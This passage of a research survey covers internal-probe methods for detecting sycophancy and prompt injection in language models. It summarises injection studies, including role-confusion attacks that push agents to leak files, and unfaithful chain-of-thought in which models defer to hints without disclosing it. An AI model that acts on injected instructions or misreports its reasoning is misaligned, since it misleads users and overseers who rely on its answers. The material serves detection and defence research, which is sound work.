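where c is the credibility it gives the speaker and g is a strength that applies to every claim. If g is 2, a user with a credibility of 1 moves the answer by 2 and a textbook with a credibility of 3 moves it by 6. Halving g reduces these shifts to 1 and 3, which resembles the effect of pruning. Lowering only the user's credibility would reduce deference and leave the textbook's influence at 6. In such a model, deference would have no mechanism of its own, but a selective remedy would still exist. The weights that the two selections do not share are a natural place to look for it.

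Ma and colleagues looked for a selective remedy by removing the overlap between two steering directions. If v_y is the direction for yielding to pressure and v_u the direction for updating on evidence, they computed

v_y′ = v_y − [(v_y · v_u) / ‖v_u‖²] v_u

With v_y = (2, 0) and v_u = (1, 1), the adjusted direction is (1, −1), which is at right angles to v_u. The experiment covered 36 combinations of model, component and objective. A result counted as selective if yielding did not increase and updating improved both when the evidence came from a reference note and when the same evidence came from the user. The adjustment raised the number of selective results from 5 to 10. The gains were small and came from one benchmark, and in Gemma the best result came from the unadjusted directions, so the experiment shows only that some separation is possible.

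### Training models to resist and accept persuasion

Retraining can change a model's weights, but the training data may teach the model to resist every suggestion from a user. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains a model to answer a question containing a user's wrong suggestion as it would answer the question alone. This target is sensible when the suggestion is wrong, but applying it to every suggestion would teach the model to ignore users who are right.

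Ma and colleagues measured this trade-off using direct preference optimization. Training Llama-3.1-8B only to resist pressure reduced yielding on fact-verification questions by 32.9 percentage points, but also reduced corrections after good evidence by 53.7 points. Training it both to resist pressure and to accept good evidence worked much better in some cases. On questions about obscure facts, it yielded 46.9 points less often and corrected itself 13.5 points more often. But all four models tested still showed a trade-off on at least one of the four datasets. Qwen3-8B showed one on three datasets, perhaps because it rarely yielded in the first place.

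Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, created training data for both skills by having two small models debate trivia questions. At each turn they generated several replies, producing a tree of conversations. Each reply earned a point if its answer was correct, plus all the points earned by the replies that followed it. For example, a reply that defends the right answer and leads to one right and one wrong response earns 2, while a reply that gives in and leads only to wrong answers earns 0. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring reply, using equal numbers of examples where the model should resist and where it should accept.

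The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B on test conversations in which the other speaker was wrong half of the time.

| Training | Other speaker wrong | Other speaker right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training the model only to resist nearly destroyed its ability to accept a correct answer. It also failed to improve resistance on this test, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer. Balanced training improved both skills without any attempt to locate a mechanism, so the trade-off between them is avoidable in these models. It also stopped the model from losing accuracy when a user asked "Are you sure?", a question that had reduced the original model's accuracy from 73.1% to 40.1%.

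Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then asked what determined whether an 8-billion-parameter version changed its answer. The probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the proposed alternative predicted its choice 96% of the time. How confident either speaker sounded had no significant effect. Balanced training had taught the model to adopt whichever answer it already assigned the higher probability.

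That works for trivia, where a model can often recognize a correct answer it failed to produce. It is much less useful when the model's stored knowledge is wrong or out of date. A model that judges claims by plausibility alone would reject the reliable report of Spain's World Cup win and might accept a true claim from someone who gave no reason to believe it.

Replies in the training data were scored by whether they led to the right answer, not by how well the other speaker had supported their own answer. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) also reward progress towards the truth, scoring a reasoning step higher when it leaves the model less uncertain about the correct answer. To teach a model to respond to how well a claim is supported, developers would need examples in which support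 and plausibility differ, such as a reliable report of something unexpected and a plausible but unsupported claim.

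## Telling whether a claim is noticed from whether it is followed: evidence from prompt injection

Some of the internal signals described so far, such as Pandey's error direction, depend on what the user said, not on how the model responded. But a monitor for deference has to detect whether the user's claim is about to change the model's answer. Security researchers have the same problem with prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in a document or tool result as an instruction.

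Prompt injection lets researchers check separately whether a model noticed an instruction and whether it followed it. They know which documents contain an injected instruction, and they can see whether the model carried it out, for example by sending a file that the user never mentioned. Because many injections fail, researchers can compare failures with successes. A signal that marks only the presence of an injection should be about equally strong in both, while a signal of the injection's influence on the model should differ between them.

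### Separate probes for presence and success

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, trained one probe for presence and another for success. For each attention head, they measured how the last token of the prompt divides its attention between the developer's instructions and the outside data:

ρ = attention to instructions / (attention to instructions + attention to data)

If a head gives 30% of its attention to the instructions, 10% to the data and the rest to formatting tokens, ρ is 0.75. If an injection shifts 20 percentage points from the instructions to the data, ρ falls to 0.25. Both probes take as input the ratios for all heads, measured before the model writes anything. The presence probe was trained to distinguish clean prompts from injected ones. The success probe was trained only on injected prompts, to distinguish injections the model followed from those it ignored.

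The presence probe had an AUROC of 1.000 across six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and four tasks, including translation and summarization. When Qin and colleagues used its score to predict which injections would succeed, the AUROC was only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the success probe.

Part of the success probe's advantage may come from detecting how well the developer's instructions protect the model. The experiment used six instruction templates. When Qwen3-8B classified the sentiment of a text, 265 of 500 injections succeeded under one template and none under the two most protective ones. A score that identified only the template would have an AUROC of about 0.85 across these prompts. But the success probe also worked within a single template. Under the baseline template, 178 of 500 injections succeeded. The two probes together blocked 170 of these and rejected only 40 of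 the 322 that the model would have ignored.

Qin and colleagues also found that the two probes' weights were nearly at right angles, and concluded that noticing an injection and being hijacked by it are distinct internal phenomena. The angle is weak evidence for this, and the gap between 0.707 and 0.953 is better evidence. The researchers penalized the presence probe much more heavily for using many heads, so in Qwen3-8B it kept about 10, while the success probe kept 100 to 300. If the success probe used 200 heads, including all 10 from the presence probe, and every head had the same weight, the cosine between the probes would still be only 0.22.

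In the Mistral model they mapped, the presence probe relied mostly on heads in early layers, and the success probe mostly on heads in middle and late layers. Zhao and colleagues found a similar order for knowledge conflicts, which could be detected a few layers before the model's choice of source.

### When failed attacks score higher

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) of the security company Operant AI compared five internal readouts on Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They gave each model 2,000 prompt injections, of which 800 succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. They measured how well each readout separated the successful injections from 1,000 harmless prompts in the same format, and then how well it separated the failed injections from the same prompts.

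PIShield applies a linear probe to the last token of the prompt to detect whether an injection is present. Another classifier for presence looks for concepts such as "fake" and "injection" using the Jacobian lens, which lists words the model is disposed to say. Attention Tracker measures how much selected heads shift attention from the user's task to the untrusted text. An exposure probe detects that a model has just read an injection, and a role probe measures how much the model's internal representation of the untrusted text resembles that of a system instruction.

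| Readout | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

PIShield and the Jacobian lens detected failed injections better than successful ones in both models. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy to recognize and therefore to reject, while a subtler one leaves a weaker trace but influences the reply more. If so, a strong signal that an injection is present can mean that the model is about to reject it.

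These figures don't directly measure how well a readout separates successful injections from failed ones, because each group is compared with harmless prompts. But the average scores on Qwen show the same pattern. Attention Tracker averaged 0.808 on successful injections and 0.475 on failed ones, while PIShield averaged 0.594 on successful injections and 0.856 on failed ones.

The successful and failed injections may also have differed in wording, length or type. To make the test harder, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed injections with strengthened versions that succeeded. These make up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma, so a readout could score successes differently from failures just because of features of the strengthened versions. On Qwen they make up only 53 of 800 successes, yet every readout's scores differ in the same direction as on Gemma, so the strengthened versions are unlikely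 to explain the whole pattern.

What a readout tracks depends on more than its training label. The exposure probe learned from presence labels but detected successful injections better in both models. Attention Tracker also chose its heads by comparing normal text with injected text. Its advantage probably comes from measuring attention, which carries information from an instruction to the point where the reply begins. A model can't follow the instruction without that information. The presence probe in *BASIS* also uses attention, which may be why its score predicted success somewhat better than chance.

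A single detection score can hide these differences. Over all injections on Gemma, PIShield had an AUROC of 0.935 and Attention Tracker 0.707, yet Attention Tracker was better at detecting the injections that worked. *RAP-ID*, by Yang, Peng and colleagues, describes a detector that combines a text's resemblance to instructions, the attention it draws from the system prompt and the risk concepts it activates. A high combined score doesn't show whether the model noticed the text, followed it or both.

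### Noticing an instruction and acting on it anyway

The exposure probe comes from Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They studied models working as agents on tasks such as banking and travel planning, and labeled each turn by whether the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of what the model did next. In eight open-weight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 when the environment, attack and agent instructions were all new. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose each model's best layer using the same test data.

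Another language model judged Qwen3-8B's written reasoning and next action in 634 turns, all from the hardest settings. In each turn, Qwen had read an injection and the probe had detected it. In 47.0% of the turns, Qwen identified the risk in its reasoning but did not defend itself successfully. In 22.1%, it identified the risk and acted safely. In the other 30.9%, its reasoning never mentioned the risk.

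The 47.0% resembles the registered-but-overridden account of deference, except that here the model's reasoning stated the problem. In the turns where the reasoning never mentioned the risk, the probe had detected something, but not necessarily a threat. To identify it, Dong and colleagues wrote 128 possible descriptions, such as "Prompt-injection risk is present." They measured how strongly each model endorsed each description, and how closely that endorsement tracked both the probe's score and the actual presence of an injection. The general statement about risk was not the best match for any model. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond.

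A model may therefore register that an instruction is in an unusual place without representing it as illegitimate. A probe's label can be even shallower. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* reports a probe that reached 0.998, although its label marked only whether a surface for injection was present. Noticing a user's claim could likewise mean registering that the user mentioned Sydney, that Sydney contradicts the model's stored knowledge, or that the user gave no support for it. A probe for one of these might not detect the others.

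Even a signal that the model fails to act on can be used to trigger a defense. When the exposure probe fired, Dong and colleagues inserted a short instruction at the start of the model's reasoning to keep to the user's task. This reduced the success rate of injections on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9% in difficult settings. The probe helped mainly by limiting the intervention to the turns that needed it. Inserting the instruction at every turn worked about as well against injections, at 3.6%, but Qwen then completed only 54.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 69.1% with the probe.

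A conflict probe could similarly trigger an inserted passage that prompts the model to check a user's claim. The probe would also fire when the user's correction is right, so the passage would have to instruct the model to assess how well the claim is supported, not simply to keep its answer.

### Whose voice the model takes a text to be

Chat models receive everything as one stream of tokens, in which special markers show whether a passage comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models' internal representations respect these markers. They took ordinary web text, wrapped identical passages in the markers for five roles and trained a linear probe to identify the role from the activation at each token. Because the words were the same in every role, the probe could learn only the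 effect of the markers. Its output for the user role, which they call Userness, is

Userness(t) = P(user | h(t))

where h(t) is the activation at token t. They define equivalent scores for the other roles, including one for the model's own reasoning.

The probe also responded to style. Ye and colleagues took user messages from 200 real conversations and marked them as tool output. Userness stayed between 76% and 88% across four models, though it should have fallen to near zero if the markers determined the role the models assigned. The score for the tool role never exceeded 20%. The models represented each message as coming from the kind of speaker it sounded like.

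This reading predicted whether an injection would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, all using the same command in different surroundings, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the highest. Another 626 attempts were scored on how far the untrusted text registered as the model's own reasoning, and the success rate rose with that score from 9% to 90%. Half of these attempts used reworded versions that kept the argument but lost the style of reasoning. Rewording lowered the average score from 79% to 29%, and in tests across several models it reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%.

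Ye and colleagues conclude that role confusion causes the failures. The experiments support this, but changes in wording or surroundings could also affect compliance for reasons unrelated to role. Steering the activations along a role direction while leaving the text unchanged would be a more direct test. The four models had at most 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may separate roles better.

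Role probes offer a way to study why a claim's apparent source affects deference. Shapira and colleagues found that, for most models, a user's report of a tool's answer was nearly as persuasive as the tool itself. This could be because models judge a text partly by what it sounds like. A researcher could use a role probe to test whether a model internally represents such a report as tool output, and whether the probe's reading predicts how far the model's answer moves. However, the probe would not measure credibility, because a careless user and an expert both speak in the user's role.

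### Training a probe on whether the answer moved

The injection results suggest labeling examples for a deference probe by whether the claim changed the model's answer. Every test prompt should contain a claim that contradicts the model's neutral answer, so that a probe can't score well just by detecting that a claim is present. Suppose a test has 100 neutral prompts and 100 with a false claim, and the model follows half of the claims. A probe that detects only whether a claim is present would have an AUROC of 0.83 at separating the prompts where the model followed the claim from all the others, but only 0.5 if tested on just the 100 prompts with a claim.

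Qin and colleagues also trained a single probe on clean and injected prompts together, labeled by whether the injection succeeded. It scored 0.949 on injected prompts, almost the same as the separate success probe. Labeling by outcome seems to matter more than excluding clean prompts from training.

A probe for movement could succeed by detecting only the model's uncertainty and nothing about the claim's influence. Liu and colleagues found, using Chinese search questions, that models are more likely to adopt a user's claim when they are uncertain, just as an injection is more likely to work when the template is weak. Comparing followed and rejected claims on questions where the model was equally confident would prevent the probe from relying on uncertainty.

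*SecFid* points out that attack-success rates don't distinguish a model that processes an injected sentence as data from one that suppresses it. A translation model can resist an injected instruction by translating it or by leaving it out of the translation. Likewise, a model that still answers Canberra may have weighed the user's claim and rejected it, or hardly used it. Labeling examples by the shift in log-odds would separate some of these cases.

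What a probe detects also depends on where it is applied. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection*, studied conflicts caused by the user, such as a request that breaks a developer's rule to reply only in JSON, a data format. They trained their detector on whether the response broke the rule. On Mistral-7B, a threshold that caught 95% of violations wrongly flagged 2.67% of compliant responses for familiar kinds of rule and 16.59% for new kinds. But the detector processes the finished response, so it may be detecting the violation in the text, which a probe at the last token of the prompt could not do.

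Labeling by movement gives a measure of influence, which researchers would still have to compare under weak and strong support.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A model follows an injected instruction by acting on it, and follows a user's claim by agreeing with it. It can often complete both the user's task and the injected instruction, but it can't sensibly answer both Canberra and Sydney when asked for Australia's capital. It can also recognize an injection without using knowledge about the world, but it needs to know the relevant fact to recognize that a user's claim is false.

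The two cases also differ in who is entitled to influence the model. In these experiments, following an injection is always a mistake, so labeling an injection as successful also labels the model's response as a failure. A user, however, is a legitimate source who may be right. The difference is clearest with tools. The model should usually give weight to a fact returned by a reliable lookup tool, but it should not obey an instruction in the tool's output that is unrelated to the task. A signal that the model is relying on the tool's output would be a warning only when it is relying on such an instruction.

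Attention measures are particularly hard to carry over from prompt injection to deference. Attention Tracker and *BASIS* divide the prompt into trusted instructions and untrusted data, but a user's question and mistaken belief often appear in the same sentence. Researchers could mark the words of the claim separately, but a model has to attend to "Sydney" to explain why it is wrong, so strong attention to the claim could accompany either agreement or correction.

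None of the studies cited here tests whether a probe trained on prompt injection detects deference to a user. Transfer is uncertain even between factual and opinion sycophancy, since Baez and colleagues' probes transferred much better in Gemma than in Llama.

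## Following deference through a written chain of reasoning

A probe at the last token of the prompt suits a model that answers immediately. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before answering, which can run to thousands of tokens. Such a model may favor the user's claim before it writes anything, or it may begin by reasoning towards Canberra and switch to the user's answer, Sydney, partway through. The chain of thought is also evidence, because it may include the model's stated reason for changing its answer.

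Reasoning doesn't necessarily protect a model from a user's false belief. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen and Doubao were more likely to change an uncertain answer to the user's false one when reasoning was switched on. With reasoning on, the models did so 56.1% and 39.8% of the time, respectively.

### Finding the sentence that commits the model

Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for where a model commits to an answer by restarting its reasoning at different sentences. They used multiple-choice science questions that each model had answered correctly in more than half of ten neutral attempts. Each question followed a short conversation in which the user expressed doubts or a personal stake and then suggested a wrong answer. In one example, the user says a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, asks what happens where tectonic plates meet, and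 suggests tidal waves and sedimentation instead of the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes.

For each sentence in the reasoning, the model writes 20 new continuations from just before the sentence and 20 from just after it. The sentence's importance is the resulting drop in accuracy:

importance(k) = accuracy from before sentence k − accuracy from after sentence k

If 16 of the 20 earlier continuations reach the right answer and 5 of the later ones do, the importance is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. A sentence in a deferring trace counts as a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.5. A sentence that raises accuracy by at least 0.5 is a correct reasoning anchor. In the tsunami example, the model at first favors earthquakes and volcanoes by about 220 to 1. The fifth sentence mentions the user's village, and the odds shift to about 11 to 1 for the user's answer.

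The study covered four models and used more than 200,000 continuations. The models were Falcon-H1R-7B and versions of Llama-8B, Qwen-7B and Qwen-1.5B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. In the Llama model, 101 of 509 conversations ended in deference, and 87% of those contained at least one strong anchor, compared with 13% of the conversations that ended correctly. Duszenko and colleagues infer that deferring depends on a few pivotal sentences, while correct reasoning is spread over many. Part of this contrast may arise because about 80% of the conversations ended correctly, so accuracy often had plenty of room to fall by half but little room to rise by half.

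The number of anchors is also hard to reconcile with their definition. The Llama traces contained 1,462 sycophantic anchors, about 14 for each deferring conversation. Accuracy can't fall by half 14 times unless it recovers in between, so the model would have to swing back and forth almost until the end, which doesn't look like commitment at a single sentence. Either these traces are much less stable than the tsunami example suggests, or the labels capture something other than what the formula defines.

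### What the activations add to the text

Duszenko and colleagues trained linear probes on the activation at the last token of each sentence. The probes distinguished sycophantic anchors from correct ones with a balanced accuracy of 84.6% in the Llama model, 79.3% in Falcon, 76.1% in Qwen-7B and 73.8% in Qwen-1.5B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so random guessing gives 50%.

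The word "user" also appears ten times as often in sycophantic anchors as in correct ones, so a probe might succeed by picking up such wording. In the study's preprint, Duszenko (2026) compares the probes with a classifier based only on which words a sentence contains. The table uses a looser threshold for anchors, an importance of 0.2.

| Model | Probe | Words only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
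| Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

Only the Llama probe clearly outperforms word counts from the text. At the stricter threshold of 0.5, the Qwen probes lead by 5.1 and 3.1 percentage points. Falcon combines a transformer with a second architecture that has a separate memory. Duszenko suggests that the signal is stored in that memory, but the study did not probe it. Word counts are also a crude measure of the text, so a language model given the same sentences might narrow the remaining gap.

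Activations carried information about how strongly a model favoured the user's answer. A small neural network that read them explained 74% of the variation in the log-odds between the right answer and the user's answer in the Llama model, and 48% to 58% in the others. Linear predictors explained only 14% to 46%, so a linear probe would miss much of this information.

Because every user suggestion in these conversations was wrong, a probe for sycophantic anchors may respond to any sentence that adopts a suggestion, including a correct one.

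### Whether the prompt already settles the answer

To find out when agreement sets in, Duszenko and colleagues also trained probes at the end of the prompt and at each of the 30 tokens before an anchor. In the Llama model, probe accuracy rose from 55.1% at the end of the prompt to 72.9% at the anchor. In the other three models, it rose from between 63% and 68% to between 74% and 78%. They conclude that agreement builds up during the reasoning and that the prompt does not determine it.

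The rise is good evidence that the reasoning matters, but the starting figures don't show that the prompt hardly matters. Suppose half of the prompts give the model a 30% chance of deferring and the other half a 70% chance. A probe that identified the two kinds of prompt perfectly would still predict the outcome with a balanced accuracy of only 70%, because the rest depends on which sentences the model samples. The share of continuations from the bare prompt in which the model defers would measure the prompt's influence more directly, and the resampling already provides it.

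Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, found more information about the model's eventual answer before its reasoning began. They gave Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag in the question's formatting. Before the model had written anything, their probes predicted with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82 whether it would switch to the hinted answer.

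Differences in method may explain much of the contrast. Mirtaheri and Belkin always took the most probable next token, so the prompt fully determined the answer, whereas Duszenko and colleagues sampled at random. Mirtaheri and Belkin also used nonlinear probes, which may have relied partly on the model's uncertainty about each question, since models switched more often on common-sense questions than on algebra.

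In Qwen, they also tracked whether a probe could tell which option an expert had suggested. On one dataset, accuracy at layer 20 was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and 95% near the end. The suggestion doesn't have to persist in the activations, because its words stay in the prompt and attention heads can retrieve them when the model is about to answer. A probe applied only in the middle would have missed it. But the probe could also detect the suggestion at the end when the model had rejected it, so detecting it doesn't show that the model is following it.

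Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) report in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* that instruction-tuned models often determine their answer before they start to reason. Steering the early representation of the answer changed which answer the models gave, and they made up reasoning to support it.

An early error signal, like the one Pandey reads at the end of the prompt, can coexist with late commitment because the signal concerns the user's claim rather than the model's answer. For example, a model could register at the outset that Sydney is wrong and have a 60% chance of answering Canberra. If it then writes, "The user seems to know Australia well," that sentence becomes part of the context, and the chance of answering Canberra might fall to 10% while the error signal stays the same. None of these studies measured both the error signal and commitment in the same traces. Doing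 so would show whether the signal persists up to the anchor or fades before it.

### Working backwards from the user's answer

Reasoning can also lead to the user's answer because the model builds the steps to fit it. In 2025, researchers traced an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using a method known as circuit tracing. The method approximates parts of the network with sparse features and measures how much each active feature contributes to later ones. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, give the weight of a link from feature s to feature t as

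A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the first feature is and w(s→t) is its influence on the second. A feature with an activity of 2 and an influence of 0.5 contributes 1.

Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the cosine of 23423, which it cannot compute directly, and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. In the trace, features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 fed into features for dividing by 5, which promoted 0.8 as the result. The model then wrote that the cosine was 0.8, when it is about 0.755, and multiplied 0.8 by 5 to reach 4.

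The model worked backward from the final answer to the cosine, although its written steps look like an ordinary calculation from the cosine to the final answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the number the user had suggested, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the new number.

They compared this with a problem the model could do, which involved the square root of 0.64. The trace ran from 64 to its square root, 8. When the user's suggestion changed, the model did some second-guessing but still computed 8 each time and finished with the right answer. So in an honest calculation, the intermediate step stays the same when the user's answer changes.

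The cosine case is not quite deference against a belief, because the model had no answer of its own. Without a suggestion, it wrote that it was using a calculator but apparently guessed. The trace also doesn't explain why the model used the user's number, because the method doesn't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. The trace covers a single case in an older model, and no later study appears to have repeated it on a newer one.

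Later work uses the same kind of evidence more broadly. Shen and colleagues trace a small circuit for each sentence of a model's reasoning and link the circuits into a graph. They compare this graph with a second one, built from the model's average activation over each sentence, and treat a large mismatch as a sign that the reasoning is unfaithful. Their method outperformed existing detectors on four datasets, but it tests for unfaithful reasoning in general and doesn't establish that a user's answer caused the mismatch.

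### Sycophancy in the reasoning and in the answer

If a user wrongly claims that Sydney is Australia's capital, a model might conclude in its reasoning that the capital is Canberra and then answer Sydney, or accept the user's claim in its reasoning and still answer Canberra. *Talked Out of the Truth* scored the reasoning and the final answer separately in five models that reason about images, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Language models judged whether the reasoning gave in to the user's wrong claim and whether the final answer switched to it.

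The sycophancy scores for reasoning and answers almost always agreed. The two rates differed by an average of 1.39 percentage points when the user's claim came with the question, and by 0.77 points when the user objected after a first answer. The most notable mismatch was sycophantic reasoning followed by a correct answer, which made up 3.30% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses in the first setting and 0.84% in the second. The agreement may be slightly inflated because the same judges scored both parts and could see whether the answer had changed, though human annotators largely agreed with the judges' labels.

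To test whether the reasoning determines the answer, the researchers took questions on which a model had given in under all five kinds of pressure. They replaced the sycophantic reasoning with the correct reasoning the same model had written without pressure, left the user's claim in place, and let the model write only the final answer. This corrected 79.2% of the answers to mathematical problems, but only 31.4% of the answers to yes/no questions about pathology images.

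The mathematical result shows that a model will usually follow correct reasoning placed in its context, even when the user's claim is still there. It is weaker evidence about what caused the original error, because the restored reasoning leads directly to the right answer and the model may simply repeat it. The pathology result is more surprising because, in most of those cases, the model gave the user's answer immediately after its own argument for the opposite one. The user's claim must therefore have influenced the answer other than through the written argument.

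### Whether the reasoning discloses the user's influence

To test whether a model discloses a hint's influence, researchers usually add a hint to a question, keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Anthropic ran this test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

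In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on twelve open-weight reasoning models, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The hint labeled as sycophancy attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, so it measures deference to a cited expert more than to the user's opinion. Models acknowledged this hint 53.9% of the time, compared with 79.4% for an answer key obtained without authorization.

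These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgment. A second classifier, which first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", gave a rate of 97.3% for the professor hint. Sonnet 4 instead judged whether the answer depended on the hint. The reasoning seems to mention the professor in nearly all cases, but it presents the professor's view as a reason for the answer in only about half. Such differences may also help explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, although Young's hints were more explicit and the model may have changed.

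A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the final answer learns much less. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the models may also have been brief because the prompt told them to select exactly one answer and did not ask for an explanation.

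*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that models followed sycophantic hints 45.5% of the time and acknowledged them 43.6% of the time, and it treats this as hidden influence. But the percentages correspond to 50 and 48 of the same 110 responses. Anywhere from 2 to 50 responses could have followed the hint without acknowledging it, depending on how many of the 48 acknowledgments came from responses that followed the hint.

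Disclosure may also depend on whether the hint seems improper. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If this holds for users' claims, a model could accept a good correction without mentioning it and explain at length why it followed a suspicious one, so not mentioning the user would be a poor sign of deference.

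### Using the text and the activations together

Written reasoning can show things that a probe has to be trained to find, such as the mention of the user's village in the tsunami example. Researchers can also delete, replace or resample its sentences without access to the model's activations. But the reasoning can omit the user's influence, or present a step derived from the user's answer as an independent calculation.

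Mirtaheri and Belkin compared probes with GPT-5-nano reading the full text, using responses that ended in the hinted answer. Both methods had to predict whether the model would have given a different answer without the hint, which resembles separating deference from genuine agreement. Probes at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, by a wide margin in Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one in Llama. Probes at the start did about as well as GPT-5-nano.

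The comparison favors the probes, because the researchers removed traces that mentioned the hint and GPT-5-nano is a small model. The probes' task may also have been easier than it appears, because hinted answers that a model would have chosen anyway are usually right, while those it chooses because of the hint are usually wrong. A probe that detects false answers would therefore do well without detecting the hint's influence, as with the agreement grid of Vennemeyer and colleagues.

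To avoid this problem in cases like the cosine example, a researcher can keep the question fixed, change only the answer the user suggests, and see which steps of the reasoning change. If the model reports a different cosine each time, the user's answer is determining the calculation, however the model explains it in writing. Repeating the check with a reliable source in place of the user would show whether the model treats the two differently.

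## Checking a probe for deference before relying on it

A probe can separate deferring answers from others with an AUROC of 0.99 without detecting deference. It may instead be detecting apologies in the deferring answers, or features of the single dataset they all came from. Anyone who wants to rely on a probe should look for such shortcuts first, starting with the easiest checks.

### Shuffled labels and text-only baselines

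The simplest check is to shuffle the labels in the training data, retrain the probe and test it on the real labels. The retrained probe should do no better than chance. A score far from 0.5 suggests a fault in the procedure, such as choosing the best of many layers by its test score.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, retrained a probe on shuffled labels to check it. The probe was meant to detect prompt injection in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they used to choose actions on web pages. The retrained probe fitted the shuffled training labels perfectly, but its AUROC on the real test labels was 0.492, about chance. With 107,520 inputs per example, the probe could have fitted almost any set of labels, so a high score on training data is very little evidence that it detects prompt injection.

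With the correct labels, the probe scored 0.998 at detecting malicious banners on a screenshot. The shuffled-label check ruled out memorized noise as the source of this score, but the probe still wasn't detecting attacks specifically. Li and colleagues replaced each banner's text with gibberish of the same length, in the same place, font and color. The probe separated these gibberish banners from clean screenshots equally well (0.998) but could not tell them from malicious ones (0.489). It was better at telling malicious banners from ones with harmless instructions (0.718), so it may have detected some meaning. The comparisons between banners are rough because they used only 20 of each kind.

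The researchers also hid injections in the text of web pages and tool results, where their probes reached only 0.705 and 0.771. A classifier that used no activations scored 1.000, using only the step in the task, the total number of steps, the length of the prompt, and how much longer the prompt was than its clean version. The difference in length is enough to identify an injection, because an injection always adds text. When such a baseline succeeds, the test can't show whether a probe detects anything more than length.

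A deference probe should be compared with at least two baselines. One should use only the turn number and message lengths. Another should use all the text up to the token the probe reads, which is a stricter test than the word counts Duszenko and colleagues used. If a baseline matches the probe, the probe may still be detecting something internal, but its score is no longer evidence of that.

### Matched negatives

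Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found similar shortcuts in six open models working as agents. The standard test compares moments just after an injection with other moments in the same attacked runs. On this test, seven numbers describing position and length gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

They then compared each attack with its clean twin, the same moment in a run without the injection. A probe built the same way as Dong and colleagues' exposure probe still ranked attacks above their twins, with a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications. But at the default threshold it flagged 80% of the twins. It also flagged 98% of look-alikes, which are harmless notices formatted like the attack.

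Adding such cases to the training data as negatives removed most of these false alarms. The table shows the effect of each addition on one type of classifier.

| Added as negatives | Twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 96% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
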